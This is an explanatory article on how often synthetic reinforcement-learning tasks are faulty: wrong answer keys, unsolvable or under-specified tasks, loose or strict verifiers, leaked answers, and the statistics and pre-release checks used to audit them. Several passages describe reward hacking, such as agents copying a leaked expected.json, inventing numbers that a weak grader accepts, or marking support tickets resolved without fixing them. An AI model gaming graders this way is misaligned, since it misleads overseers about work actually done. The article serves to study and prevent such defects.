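# Measured defect rates in synthetic task datasets for reinforcement learning

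## What a synthetic training task contains and how it can be wrong

A synthetic task dataset is a collection of exercises written wholly or partly by language models to train other language models. Each exercise includes an answer key, a set of tests, or a script that inspects the result, so that it can be graded automatically. Developers use these datasets for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts an exercise many times and the attempts that earn a reward become more likely. Some exercises have the wrong answer in the key, some have no solution, and some have tests that accept broken work. The defect rate is the share of audited exercises that turn out to be faulty. Published rates range from about one percent to over ninety percent, largely because auditors count different things.

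The collections are too large for anyone to read in full. *Scaling Agentic RL*, a July 2026 catalogue from the training infrastructure company Prime Intellect, lists 23 collections with about 365,000 tasks in total, a mixture of human-written and model-written material. At that size, an auditor has to check a sample or use programs and other models to judge the tasks.

### From grade to training signal

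The verifier is the program, key or model that decides whether an attempt earns reward. In the simplest setting it returns 1 or 0. One common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model make a group of attempts at the same task and scores each attempt against the others. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, write this score, the advantage of attempt *i*, as

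$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that a model makes eight attempts and two earn reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each rewarded attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the other six about −0.58. Training makes the two more likely and the six less likely. If all eight fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

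A false positive is a wrong attempt that the verifier rewards, and it receives the same +1.73 as a correct one. A false negative is a correct attempt that the verifier rejects, and it receives the same −0.58 as a wrong one. These mistakes do not average out as random errors would. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time, so the reward for that program on that task stays the same throughout training.

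### Three invented tasks and their faults

A synthetic training task can be a math problem, such as "A shop sells pens in packs of 4 and packs of 7. What is the largest number of pens that a customer cannot buy exactly?" The answer is 17. A model may have written the problem, the worked solution and the answer key, and a developer may have written the few lines of code that compare a reply with the key. If the key is mistakenly 18, an easy error to make because every quantity from 18 upwards is possible, a model that answers 17 gets no reward, while a model that makes the same error is rewarded. A wrong key therefore produces both false negatives and false positives.

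If the packs held 4 and 6 pens, the task would be unsolvable. Even-sized packs can never add up to an odd number, so there is no largest number of pens that they cannot make, and correct reasoning cannot reach whatever number is in the key. The comparison between the reply and the key can also fail. It is too strict if it rejects "17 pens" because the key has only digits, and too lenient if it looks for 17 anywhere in the reply, because a reply that lists every number up to 20 would then pass.

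Programming tasks have more parts. The prompt might be "Write a function `second_largest(numbers)` that returns the second largest number in a list." The pipeline also needs a reference solution, some test inputs, and an expected output for each input, known as a label. A model can supply all of these. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competitive programming dataset in which one model formulates the problems, two others write candidate solutions, and a model produces the test inputs. The label for each input is the output that most of the candidates return. If most candidates share a bug that produces the same wrong output, that output becomes the label.

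If every test of `second_largest` uses a list of three numbers, the verifier is too lenient. The program `sorted(numbers)[1]` returns the second smallest number, which in a list of three is also the second largest, so it passes every test but wrongly returns 2 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. If a test with [4, 4, 1] is added, the task is also under-specified, meaning that its verifier requires something the prompt does not state. A programmer could reasonably return either 4 or 1, but only one of these answers matches the label. The usual check before release is to run the reference solution, which exposes neither fault because the reference solution passes in both cases.

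A single sentence missing from a task can greatly change how often a model passes it. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, each with the tests that accompanied the eventual fix. Their model failed all eight attempts at one task from the `moto` library. After they added one sentence stating the missing requirement, it passed seven out of eight.

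An agent task also includes a computer environment, which can have defects of its own. For example, a container might hold a web server's logs for March in `/data/logs`, and the instruction might ask the agent to write the number of requests that ended in error 500 on each day to `report.json`. The task consists of the instruction, the recipe that builds the container, the files inside it and the grading script. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) had one model write all four. If the script checks only that the file exists and holds 31 whole numbers, the agent can pass with invented numbers. If the generating model left `expected.json` beside the logs, the agent can pass by copying it. If the recipe never put the logs into the container, no honest attempt can pass. And if the instruction asks only for an empty file called `report.json`, the task is trivial, so all attempts pass legitimately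 and every advantage is zero.

Yao and colleagues found a task in the TMAX collection in which the agent had to make a web server listen on `127.0.0.1:8080`, but the grader searched the configuration for `listen 8080;` and so rejected solutions that followed the instruction literally. In another task, the agent had to reconstruct three events from a video, a binary and captured network traffic, but the container held all three events in a readable file named `ground_truth.json`. Another grader needed a reference program that the setup never created. Auriel W's *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* describes a customer-support environment that gives a reward when a ticket's status changes to "resolved", so a model learns to mark tickets resolved whether or not the customer still has the problem.

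| Defect | Invented case | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key or label | 18 stored in place of 17 | False negatives; false positives for attempts with the same slip |
| Unsolvable | Logs missing from the container | No reward |
| Under-specified | [4, 4, 1] with one permitted output | False negatives for the other fair reading |
| Verifier too strict | "17 pens" rejected | False negatives; no reward if it rejects every reasonable attempt |
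| Verifier too lenient | Only lists of three tested | False positives |
| Answer left in the environment | `expected.json` beside the logs | Reward for the right output without the work |
| Trivial task | Create an empty file | Deserved reward, but no training signal |

The rows of the table overlap. An under-specified prompt and a too-strict verifier are often the same mismatch between prompt and verifier, named for whichever one the auditor would repair. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) treats a repository task as three documents (the issue text, the tests and the reference fix) that ought to describe the same change, and its repair agent may rewrite only the issue. Zhang and colleagues also repair the statement and, with one exception, leave the tests unchanged. Even careful labels can be ambiguous. In Yao and colleagues' example of a trivial task, the agent could open the program that the grader used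 as its reference, which by their own definitions looks more like a leaked answer.

A leaked answer also doesn't fit clearly into either kind of grading error. The copied report is correct, so an auditor who only compares outputs with the reference finds nothing wrong. The auditor has to read the trajectory, the record of the attempt, to see that the agent skipped the work.

The effect of a task that rejects correct work depends on how much it rejects. Zhang and colleagues note that if the tests reject every reasonable attempt, the task uses computing time and the model learns nothing from it. If the tests reject only some, training favours the attempts that happen to match an unstated detail. This second outcome seems worse for the model, and it is also harder to spot because the task's pass rate looks ordinary.

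### Which part a model wrote

A defect rate is hard to interpret without knowing which parts of a task a model wrote. In TMAX and X-Coder, a model wrote every part, though X-Coder seeded its generator with features extracted from 10,000 code snippets in TACO, an existing collection of programming problems. Many other datasets add a model-written part to human material. Prime Intellect describes R2E-Gym as pairing real code changes with synthesized issue texts. SWE-smith plants bugs in working projects and keeps the existing tests that catch them. MBPP+ keeps the problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and adds about a hundred generated tests to the roughly three that each problem already had.

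A fault in one of these mixed datasets may come from the human-written parts. SWE-Gym is not synthetic, since people wrote both its issue texts and its tests, but Zhang and colleagues judged that 55% of the 2,001 tasks they assessed had a test that rejects correct fixes. A dataset that paired model-written issue texts with tests of that kind would have much of the same problem, though a careful model-written issue text could state a requirement that the original reporter left out.

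### What the auditor counts

Audits use names like "error rate" for at least four quantities: the share of tasks that have a fault, the share of labels that are wrong, the share of generated tests that are faulty, and the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong.

An invented dataset shows the difference. It has 100 programming tasks, each with 5 generated tests. Each test runs the program on 4 inputs and compares each output with a stored label, so the dataset has 500 tests and 2,000 labels. Twenty labels are wrong, two in each of 10 tasks, and no test has more than one wrong label. Another 15 tasks have correct labels but tests that a wrong program could pass. A model makes 8 attempts at each task. Of the 800 attempts, 400 earn reward, and 24 of those 400 are wrong.

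| Item counted | Faulty | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 20 | 2,000 | 1% |
| Generated tests with a wrong label | 20 | 500 | 4% |
| Rewarded attempts that are wrong | 24 | 400 | 6% |
| Tasks with a wrong label | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Tasks with either fault | 25 | 100 | 25% |

All five rates are accurate. The rate for attempts also depends on the model that made them, since a stronger model might write fewer wrong programs and leave the same loose tests unexploited. The rate for tasks can only rise as the auditor searches harder, because a single wrong attempt that passes permanently marks a task as faulty.

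Real audits show gaps of this kind. Wu and colleagues tested their method of choosing reference solutions on 500 TACO problems with trusted tests. The chosen solutions failed 7.85% of the individual test cases, and 15% of the problems had a solution that failed at least one. They report the lower number as the error rate of their solutions. In SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues classed 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches as wrong. Of the 432 tasks with a passing patch, 224 (52%) had at least one passing patch that was wrong.

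*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports defect rates for three of the four units. Of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of human bug reports, 22.4% accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. Of the tests that a model wrote to close such gaps, 61.9% failed on the reference fix. Of 873 trajectories from SWE-smith that had passed their tests, a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. These rates can't be converted into one another because they measure different units.

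### From a sample to an interval

Most audits inspect a sample, and a sample gives a range for the whole dataset rather than a single number. When people checked 150 randomly drawn X-Coder tasks, 19 had a wrong reference solution, which is 12.7%. Another 150 tasks would probably have given a somewhat different count. The Wilson interval, which the US standards institute NIST traces to work by Wilson in 1927, turns the count into a range. For a sample of $n$ items with an observed faulty share $\hat p$, its limits are

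$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here $\hat p = 0.1267$ and $n = 150$. The first two terms of the numerator add up to 0.1395, the part after the ± comes to 0.0547, and the denominator is 1.0256. The limits are therefore 0.0848/1.0256 and 0.1942/1.0256, or about 8% and 19%. A sample ten times as large with the same faulty share would have narrowed the range to about 11% to 14%.

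The textbook interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 7% to 18% for the same sample, which is close enough to Wilson's. But it is misleading when faults are rare. If an auditor finds no fault in 30 tasks, the textbook interval runs from zero to zero, as if the dataset were certain to have no faults, while Wilson's runs from zero to 11%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that the textbook interval is erratic in far more cases than its users assume, and recommends Wilson's, among others, for small samples.

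A confidence interval accounts for random sampling error but not for an auditor's misjudgments, and it requires a random sample. Rajan's 49 tasks were the first 50 in the dataset's order, minus one that would not run, and all came from two software projects, so the 22.4% figure can't be generalized statistically to the rest of the benchmark.

The items must also be independent, but labels and attempts from the same task are not. In the study of leaky tests, Zhang examined 2,821 attempts that had passed the original MBPP tests but failed the additional ones, and found verified bugs in 47.6% of them. If the attempts are treated as independent, the interval for that share is roughly 46% to 49%. Zhang instead resampled whole tasks, which kept attempts with a common fault together, and got an interval of 36% to 61%.

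## What generation pipelines check before release and what those checks miss

Developers check the tasks they generate and repair or discard those that fail. An audit of a released dataset therefore measures the residual defect rate, the share of released tasks that are still faulty after those checks. Five checks are common.

| Check | Procedure | The task stays if |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Several solvers answer the problem without seeing the key | Most or all give the same answer |
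| Reference check | Run the reference solution, then the verifier | The verifier accepts |
| Empty-attempt check | Run the verifier with no work done | The verifier rejects |
| Model judge | A language model reads the task against a list of faults | It reports no serious fault |
| Pass-rate filter | A solver attempts the task several times | Some attempts pass, but not all |

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection used all five. Reflection gathered several million tasks from open collections, vendors and its own generators to train its Beam model, and kept nearly one million. It also removed sound tasks that were too easy, so the share removed is not a defect rate.

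### Agreement among solvers

In the pen problem from the previous section, the answer key was 18, but the right answer was 17. If a developer has a model solve the problem five times and four of the answers are 17, the key is suspect. Reflection used a strict form of this check on some math and science questions. It had several independent solvers work out the answer and accepted the question only if they agreed.

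Agreement works well against errors that vary from one solver to the next. If each of five solvers has an independent 20% chance of error, three or more are wrong on only 5.8% of problems. But if a fifth of the problems contain a phrase that every solver misreads the same way, all five agree on a wrong answer to those problems, and more samples won't help. Repeated samples from one model are likely to share misreadings.

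Agreement among programs has the same limit, since the programs may share a bug. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) runs test inputs through a panel of accepted programs and describes a unanimous output as a measure of "panel agreement, not semantic truth". X-Coder's majority-vote labels also have this weakness.

Ambiguous prompts can also pass. Five solvers of `second_largest` might all return 4 for the list [4, 4, 1] because sorting the list is the obvious method, though 1 is equally valid. The check also discards sound problems that are so hard that solvers disagree.

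Reflection tried to separate these cases for its web search questions. When solvers repeatedly gave the same answer and it differed from the key, a model compared the two. If the model chose the solvers' answer, the key was probably wrong. If neither answer met the question's conditions, the question was contradictory, and if both did, it was under-specified. Reflection dropped the question in all three cases.

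### Running the reference solution and running nothing

For the reference check, the developer runs the reference solution in a fresh container and then runs the verifier, which should give full reward. For the empty-attempt check, the developer runs the verifier in another fresh container without attempting the task, and it should give no reward. Tests that depend on timing or a network connection can give different results each time, so one run isn't enough. For its command-line tasks, Reflection required full reward in all five runs of the reference solution and zero in all five empty runs. Prime Intellect retried failures up to ten times to separate unreliable tests from broken ones.

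The reference check exposes containers that won't build, missing packages, time limits that are too short, and labels that contradict the reference solution. The empty-attempt check exposes verifiers that give reward when no work has been done, for instance because the starting files already pass the tests.

The two checks test the verifier on only two attempts, the reference solution and an empty one. A grader that only looks for a file called `report.json` passes both checks, because the reference solution creates the file and the empty attempt doesn't. A task that leaves the answer in a readable file also passes, because neither attempt looks for it.

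Tests that are too strict also pass both checks. A reference fix passes its own tests by construction, so the reference check can't show that those tests reject other correct fixes. Prime Intellect gives examples from repository tasks, where tests may require a particular error message, the name of a private helper function or an exact return format. A wrong reference solution can also pass if a model wrote both the solution and the tests and misread the task the same way in each.

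Another reason Reflection calls these runs "necessary but not sufficient" is that a reference script doesn't always follow the route an agent would take, so it can succeed in an environment that lacks a tool the agent needs.

A better test of a verifier would use many programs. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) proposes collecting a set $\mathcal{P}^+$ of independently validated correct programs and a set $\mathcal{P}^-$ of independently built faulty ones, and reporting two shares for a test suite $T$:

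$$\operatorname{RejectLegal}(T) = \frac{\#\{p \in \mathcal{P}^+ : T \text{ rejects } p\}}{|\mathcal{P}^+|}, \qquad \operatorname{DetectFault}(T) = \frac{\#\{p \in \mathcal{P}^- : T \text{ rejects } p\}}{|\mathcal{P}^-|}$$

Suppose a test suite rejects 19 of 20 faulty programs and 8 of 20 correct ones. It detects 95% of the faulty programs but also rejects 40% of the correct ones. The reference check calculates this second share, RejectLegal, on a single correct program, and the tests were often designed around that program. Larger sets take more work to build because someone has to establish which programs are correct. The paper recommends measuring both shares and does not present them as something existing studies report.

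Reflection has agents do part of this work. For repository tasks, one agent looks for requirements in the tests that the prompt doesn't justify and, where practical, writes an alternative solution to show that the verifier rejects it. For command-line tasks, an adversarial agent given a catalogue of known exploits tries to earn full reward for wrong or incomplete work. Reflection removed every task where this agent succeeded, but a task may survive only because the agent didn't find a working exploit.

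### Review by a model judge

Unlike the two runs, a model judge can compare the prompt with the verifier, so it is the main defence against under-specified tasks. It can also detect tests that are too loose and prompts that reveal the solution.

In its stricter review of repository tasks, Reflection asked a model whether a solver could work out every tested requirement from what it can see, whether the tests enforce the requested behaviour, and whether they would reject trivial or incomplete solutions. The model didn't see the reference solution, which would have given it information the solver won't have. Reflection asked each question three times and rejected the task if any valid answer was no.

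This rule catches more faults but also rejects more sound tasks. If each call had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a sound task, and the nine calls were independent, the review would reject 37% of sound tasks. In practice the calls probably make many of the same mistakes, so the review would reject fewer sound tasks than that, but asking three times would also catch fewer additional faults.

A judge can miss faults that aren't on its list. Reflection found that some of its synthetic tasks gave the agent a "black-box" program that it could open and reverse-engineer, and broadened its definitions after finding such flaws. A judge that only reads the files can also miss an environment that fails when an agent uses it, and may be unable to spot a wrong answer key for a problem it can't solve.

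A judge may also miss the same defects that the generator misses. For office tasks such as reports and spreadsheets, Reflection had an agent write the whole task and revise it for up to ten rounds in response to a judge from the same model family. A model from a different family then voted three times on five classes of defect in the accepted tasks. Only about 42% of the tasks survived. That rate alone doesn't show whether the first judge missed many defects or the second rejected many sound tasks. The repeated feedback could also have led the agent to satisfy the first judge without making the task sound.

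### Filtering by pass rate

The pass-rate filter adds little work for a developer who already needs to measure how hard each task is. Tasks that a solver always passes are probably trivial. Tasks that it never passes may be unsolvable, have a wrong key or have a verifier that rejects every reasonable attempt, and audits of repository tasks find false negatives concentrated in this group. But some of these tasks may just be hard. A solver with a one-in-ten chance of success at a sound task fails three attempts in a row 73% of the time. Reflection discarded command-line tasks that a strong model repeatedly failed, but acknowledged that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible.

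How many tasks a solvability filter discards depends on which model attempts them. *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillSynth, a pipeline that generates Linux terminal tasks for agents. Hy3 Preview, a Tencent model, failed all three attempts at 1,352 of the pipeline's 3,560 tasks, or 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all three attempts at only 121. A filter based on Hy3 Preview would therefore have discarded at least 1,231 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 could pass, as judged by the tasks' own tests.

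The filter is least likely to catch faults that leave the pass rate in the middle. If a loose test accepts half of the wrong attempts, or an over-strict one rejects half of the correct attempts, the task looks usefully difficult. A leaked answer has the same effect if the model finds it in only some attempts.

Comparing a weak model's results with a strong model's gives some protection against defective questions. Reflection removed math and science questions on which the weak model did better, because a plausible wrong key tends to reward the weaker model's mistakes, as the key of 18 does in the pen problem. For web search, Reflection kept questions on which the strong model's pass rate was at least 12.5 percentage points higher than the weak model's, or on which the weak model never succeeded. The second condition lets through questions that neither model can answer, so other filters are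 needed to remove unsolvable questions.

### From draft defects to residual defects

How many faulty tasks remain depends on three quantities. Let $d$ be the share of drafts that are faulty, $c$ the share of faulty drafts that the checks catch, and $f$ the share of sound drafts that the checks drop by mistake. The residual defect rate is

$$r = \frac{d(1-c)}{d(1-c) + (1-d)(1-f)}$$

The numerator is the share of drafts that are faulty and pass the checks, and the denominator is the share of all drafts that pass. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 drafts, 20% are faulty ($d$ = 20%) and the checks wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones ($f$ = 5%), so 760 of the 800 sound drafts pass. If the checks catch 90% of the 200 faulty drafts, 20 pass, and the residual rate is 20/780, or 2.6%. If they catch only 50%, 100 pass, and the rate is 100/860, or 11.6%.

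The value of $c$ varies by kind of defect. It may be close to 100% for containers that don't build and close to zero for over-strict tests in a pipeline that relies on the reference check. If $c$ is lower than $f$, the check raises the defect rate, because it removes a larger share of the sound tasks than of the faulty ones.

A second check helps only to the extent that it catches faults the first one missed. Two checks that each catch 70% of faults let through 9% of them if their misses are independent, but 30% if they miss the same faults. Repeating the reference check ten times helps find unreliable tests, but it can't detect a test that rejects every solution except the reference.

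### What pipelines found in their own drafts

Several developers have published the results of their pre-release checks. These figures describe drafts rather than released data, and where a model judge did the checking, a rejected task may not be defective.

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that lengthens terminal tasks over 15 rounds. In each round, a generator adds steps to a task's reference solution, then rewrites the environment, verifier and instruction to fit. The new task has to pass the reference check in a fresh sandbox before a model judge scores it on eight weighted dimensions. The match between instruction and verifier has the largest weight, at 20%. A task is rejected outright if it has hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts in the solution or a weak verifier.

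| Judge's verdict on T1 drafts | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5,902 | 39% |
| Borderline | 3,251 | 22% |
| Rejected | 5,847 | 39% |

If these verdicts are even roughly right, the reference check had let a very large number of faults through. But the rejection rate doesn't determine the defect rate. Suppose that the judge catches 90% of faulty drafts and that borderline tasks count as kept. The judge would then reject 39% of drafts if 40% were faulty and it rejected 5% of sound tasks, but also if 20% were faulty and it rejected 26% of sound tasks. Of the tasks kept, 6.6% would be faulty in the first case and 3.3% in the second. People would have to inspect a sample of both accepted and rejected tasks to tell which case is closer to the truth.

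After these verdicts, Yang and colleagues repaired 6,875 tasks by rewriting only the instructions, then audited the tasks again. Rewriting the instructions can reveal a hidden requirement but can't add a missing test. There were more repairs than rejections, so the repairs must have included tasks that weren't rejected. The counts for the three verdicts add up to 15,000, the size of the final training collection, and the account of the selection doesn't include the second audit's results. It is therefore unclear how many rejected drafts were used for training after repair.

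SkillSynth's judge rejected a far smaller share of tasks. Of 3,721 drafts, 3,423 passed both the reference check and the judge, 137 passed only the reference check, and 161 failed the reference check. The judge objected to 3.8% of the 3,560 tasks that passed the reference check, compared with 39% in T1. Much of the gap could arise because Fan and colleagues counted tasks after up to three rounds of repair, in which the generator received feedback from both checks. Repair rescued 721 tasks. Together with the 161 that never passed, at least 882 first drafts, or 24%, had failed a check. The judges and their criteria also differed.

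Of SkillSynth's failed rubric checks, 77% came from tests that required more or less than the instruction did. If each of the 137 tasks counts as one failed check, that is about 105 tasks, or 3% of all drafts. Fan and colleagues excluded the mismatched tasks from reinforcement learning but kept them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded attempts. That training used both failed and successful attempts, so a wrong test result did less harm.

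Zhao, Lei and colleagues (2026) examined by hand 100 task packages from *NexForge*, a pipeline that generates terminal and office tasks for fine-tuning. They scored each package from 1 to 5 on the clarity of the description, the completeness of the materials, whether the workspace could run, the difficulty, and the absence of leaks. Most packages scored at least 4 on every dimension, and none scored below 3 on any. The most common complaint was that a task contained more work than its stated number of hours allowed. These scores can't be turned into a defect rate because the scale sets no score below which a package counts as faulty.

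All 3,600 packages in NexForge's main terminal collection passed a check for the required core files, but only 3,501 produced at least one usable trajectory. The other 99 (2.75%) include packages that failed to build, wouldn't run in the sandbox, or ran without producing a usable record. Some in the last group may have failed because of the model rather than the task. NexForge tasks also have no verifiers or reference answers, so Zhao and colleagues had no rewards to audit for false positives or false negatives.

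## Math problems solved and graded a second time

Auditors can check a released math dataset by solving its problems again. A stronger model, several models or a human expert answers each question without seeing the answer key, and the auditor investigates every question where the new answer differs from the key. In a quicker version, a model checks each problem and its released solution for mistakes.

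*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) describes a check of this kind that flagged multiple-choice questions on which many models disagreed with the answer key, especially when they chose the same option. People then reviewed these questions and corrected or removed the faulty ones. The check misses a wrong key if the models agree with it, and agreement checks during generation have the same limitation.

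### One disagreement, several possible causes

Suppose a dataset contains this problem: "A baker has fewer than 50 muffins. If she packs them in boxes of 6, she has 4 left over. If she packs them in boxes of 8, she has 6 left over. How many muffins does she have?" The answer key is 22, but a second solver answers 46.

With two more muffins, the baker could fill every box in both cases. The number of muffins is therefore 2 less than a multiple of 24, such as 22, 46 or 70. Both 22 and 46 are below 50, so the question is at fault because it lacks a condition to rule one of them out. Small changes to the wording can make the same two answers conflict for other reasons.

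| Conditions in the question | Numbers that fit | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 muffins | 22 and 46 | The question lacks a condition |
| Fewer than 40 muffins | 22 | The second solver's answer |
| Between 30 and 50 muffins | 46 | The key |
| Fewer than 50 muffins, with 5 left over from the boxes of 8 | None | The conditions conflict |

In the last row, the boxes of 6 require an even number of muffins and the boxes of 8 require an odd number. The auditor has to work through the problem to tell these cases apart.

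The program that compares the two answers can also make mistakes. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, rule-based checkers of math answers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, though at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of these errors came from differences in language, formatting or notation. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or larger, so it would have missed a key of that size that was itself off by one.

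An answer that a checker has marked wrong may be right. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study that took model answers marked wrong and used them as deliberately false keys, but 16.4% of them turned out to be correct. Some of the original keys were incomplete, and some comparisons had failed. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports the same error in a dataset of deliberately false keys, where some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one.

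### The RV-Syn comparison

*RV-Syn* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies that apply the same check to several model-written math sets. It sampled 1,000 items from the training data of each of six methods, including its own, and gave GPT-4o each problem with its solution. GPT-4o judged either that both were correct, that the problem was faulty (inconsistent, contradictory or without a solution), or that the problem was sound but the solution had an error.

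| Method | Origin of the problems | Problem errors | Solution errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammoth2 | A model extracted questions and answers from web pages | 0.9% | 10.6% |
| JiuZhang3.0 | A model wrote problems from math-related source texts | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| MathScale | ChatGPT wrote problems from a graph of topics and knowledge points | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| ScaleQuest | A model trained to generate problems wrote them from scratch | 5.6% | 8.0% |
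| NuminaMath | People wrote some problems and models wrote others | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| RV-Syn | A model turned working programs into problems | 0.9% | 1.4% |

If the samples were random, the Wilson interval for the rate of problem errors is 4.3% to 7.2% for ScaleQuest and 0.3% to 1.3% for NuminaMath. GPT-4o therefore flagged a clearly higher share of ScaleQuest's problems, which were written from scratch. The difference between NuminaMath's 0.6% and the 0.9% for Mammoth2 and RV-Syn could easily be due to chance.

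The solution errors are harder to interpret. For their training experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced each method's solutions with new ones from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small math model, so that only the problems would differ. If the audit used that version of the data, the last column measures how often Qwen failed on each method's problems, and the solutions originally released could have had quite different error rates.

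GPT-4o also made mistakes as a grader. On benchmark problems with known answers, it flagged 5.5% of correct solutions and passed 8.1% of wrong ones. An auditor can try to correct for this. If $o$ is the share of items flagged, $a$ the share of sound items flagged by mistake, and $m$ the share of faulty items missed, the true share of faulty items is

$$p = \frac{o-a}{1-a-m}$$

GPT-4o flagged 13.6% of ScaleQuest items for either kind of error, which the formula corrects to 9.3%. It flagged 6.1% of NuminaMath items, corrected to 0.6%, and 2.3% of RV-Syn items, corrected to −3.8%. A negative rate is impossible, so GPT-4o must have raised false alarms less often on RV-Syn than on the benchmark, and the same may be true of the other sets. Depending on the number of false alarms, NuminaMath's corrected rate could be from under 1% to over 6%.

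Like GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini can be a strict grader. In a test on 2,000 math questions for *RIDE* (2025), it rejected about a fifth of another model's correct solutions, possibly because of minor errors in the steps. But some rejected solutions are wrong even though they were labelled correct. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined proofs that a dataset had labelled correct but a model had rejected. When the model was GPT-5-mini or stronger, most of these proofs did contain a critical error.

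Wang and colleagues read the roughly 14 RV-Syn solutions that GPT-4o had flagged. Most had the right final answer and only a minor error in an intermediate step. A verifier that compares final answers would reward attempts at those problems correctly, so fewer than half of the flagged solutions would give a wrong answer key.

The other five methods probably have a larger share of wrong final answers among their flagged solutions. RV-Syn first runs a program to obtain the answer. A model then turns the program into a word problem and writes a solution, and the pipeline discards the pair if the solution's answer differs from the program's. Solutions that pass this check rarely have a wrong final answer, so most of their remaining errors are in the steps. The other methods had no such check, and Wang and colleagues inspected only the flagged items from RV-Syn. The 10.6% for Mammoth2 might therefore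 include many wrong final answers, or it might consist mostly of untidy working.

The check also makes RV-Syn's low rates a poor measure of how well its model writes problems. Of the generated programs, 16% failed to run, and for 37% of the remaining problems, no solution matched the program. About 53% of the drafts passed both steps, though some of the discarded problems may have been too hard for the solver rather than defective.

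### Keys that rest on agreement

The RV-Syn table leaves out many well-known sets, including OpenMathInstruct-2, PromptCoT, Big-Math, SYNTHETIC-1 and SYNTHETIC-2. Independent re-checks of model-written math sets seem to be rare. Some developers report only how often their solvers agreed.

*SAND-Math* (Manem, Brahma and colleagues, 2025) used the model DeepSeek-R1 to write 23,437 problems and then solve each one twice. It kept the 17,578 problems (75%) on which the two answers matched. Removing duplicates and problems that overlapped with benchmarks left 16,281.

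Their next filter may have raised the share of wrong keys. To make the set difficult, they kept only the 9,211 problems that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got wrong according to the key. But if a key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong. Suppose that 5% of the 16,281 keys were wrong and that Qwen never made the same mistake as DeepSeek-R1. The filter would then keep all 814 problems with wrong keys and remove only problems with correct keys, raising the share of wrong keys from 5% to 8.8%.

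In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) generated problems specifically for reinforcement learning, 40,000 for each model they trained. They kept a problem if at least half of a solver's answers agreed, then selected problems that the model in training solved some of the time, for example in 25% to 75% of attempts. Unlike SAND-Math's filter, this selection step removes a problem with a wrong answer key if none of the model's attempts match the key. It still keeps a problem whose wrong key matches one of the model's common mistakes.

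### Faults in the question

Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *MathDebugger*, divide faulty questions into four kinds, and the kinds differ in how they affect grading.

| Kind of fault | Example | Can an answer still match a sensible key? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | Find the sum of a polygon's interior angles, with no number of sides | No |
| Contradiction | An even integer $x$ equals $2k+1$ for some integer $k$ | No |
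| Unrealistic result | The calculation gives 7.5 people | Usually |
| Unclear wording | "Tom gave Sam his pens. How many does he have?" | Only if the solver chooses the intended reading |

A missing condition or a contradiction makes a task unsolvable, but a question with an unrealistic result may still have a single calculable answer. The share of faulty questions can therefore be higher than the share of tasks that give wrong rewards.

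Liang and colleagues prompted three models to rewrite problems from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems) so that they contained particular errors. Graduate students solved and labelled the questions, and experts reviewed the labels. The resulting benchmark, MathDebugger, has 2,000 sound questions and 2,000 faulty ones, with 500 for each kind of error, so the 50% fault rate was a design choice.

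MathDebugger also has 2,000 answers to sound questions, of which 610 (30.5%) are wrong. The answers came from models chosen to vary in ability, including one with only 1.5 billion parameters, so the 30.5% isn't an estimate of the error rate in any training set.

The benchmark is more useful for measuring how well models detect faulty questions. Random guessing would classify half the questions correctly, and the best of 14 models classified about 76% correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the school problems and OpenAI's o1 did best on the competition problems. Models of that generation, from 2024 and 2025, likely judged many existing datasets, though newer ones would probably do better.

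One problem that o1 misjudged was about a triangle. A clause in it gave an angle as either 30° or 45°, but the other conditions fixed the angle at a single value. o1 treated the two values as plausible alternatives and checked each step for local consistency, but missed that the conditions as a whole contradicted the clause.

Contradictions and missing conditions were also hard to correct. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 94% of the questions with unrealistic results, but only 56% of those with contradictions and 52% of those with missing conditions.

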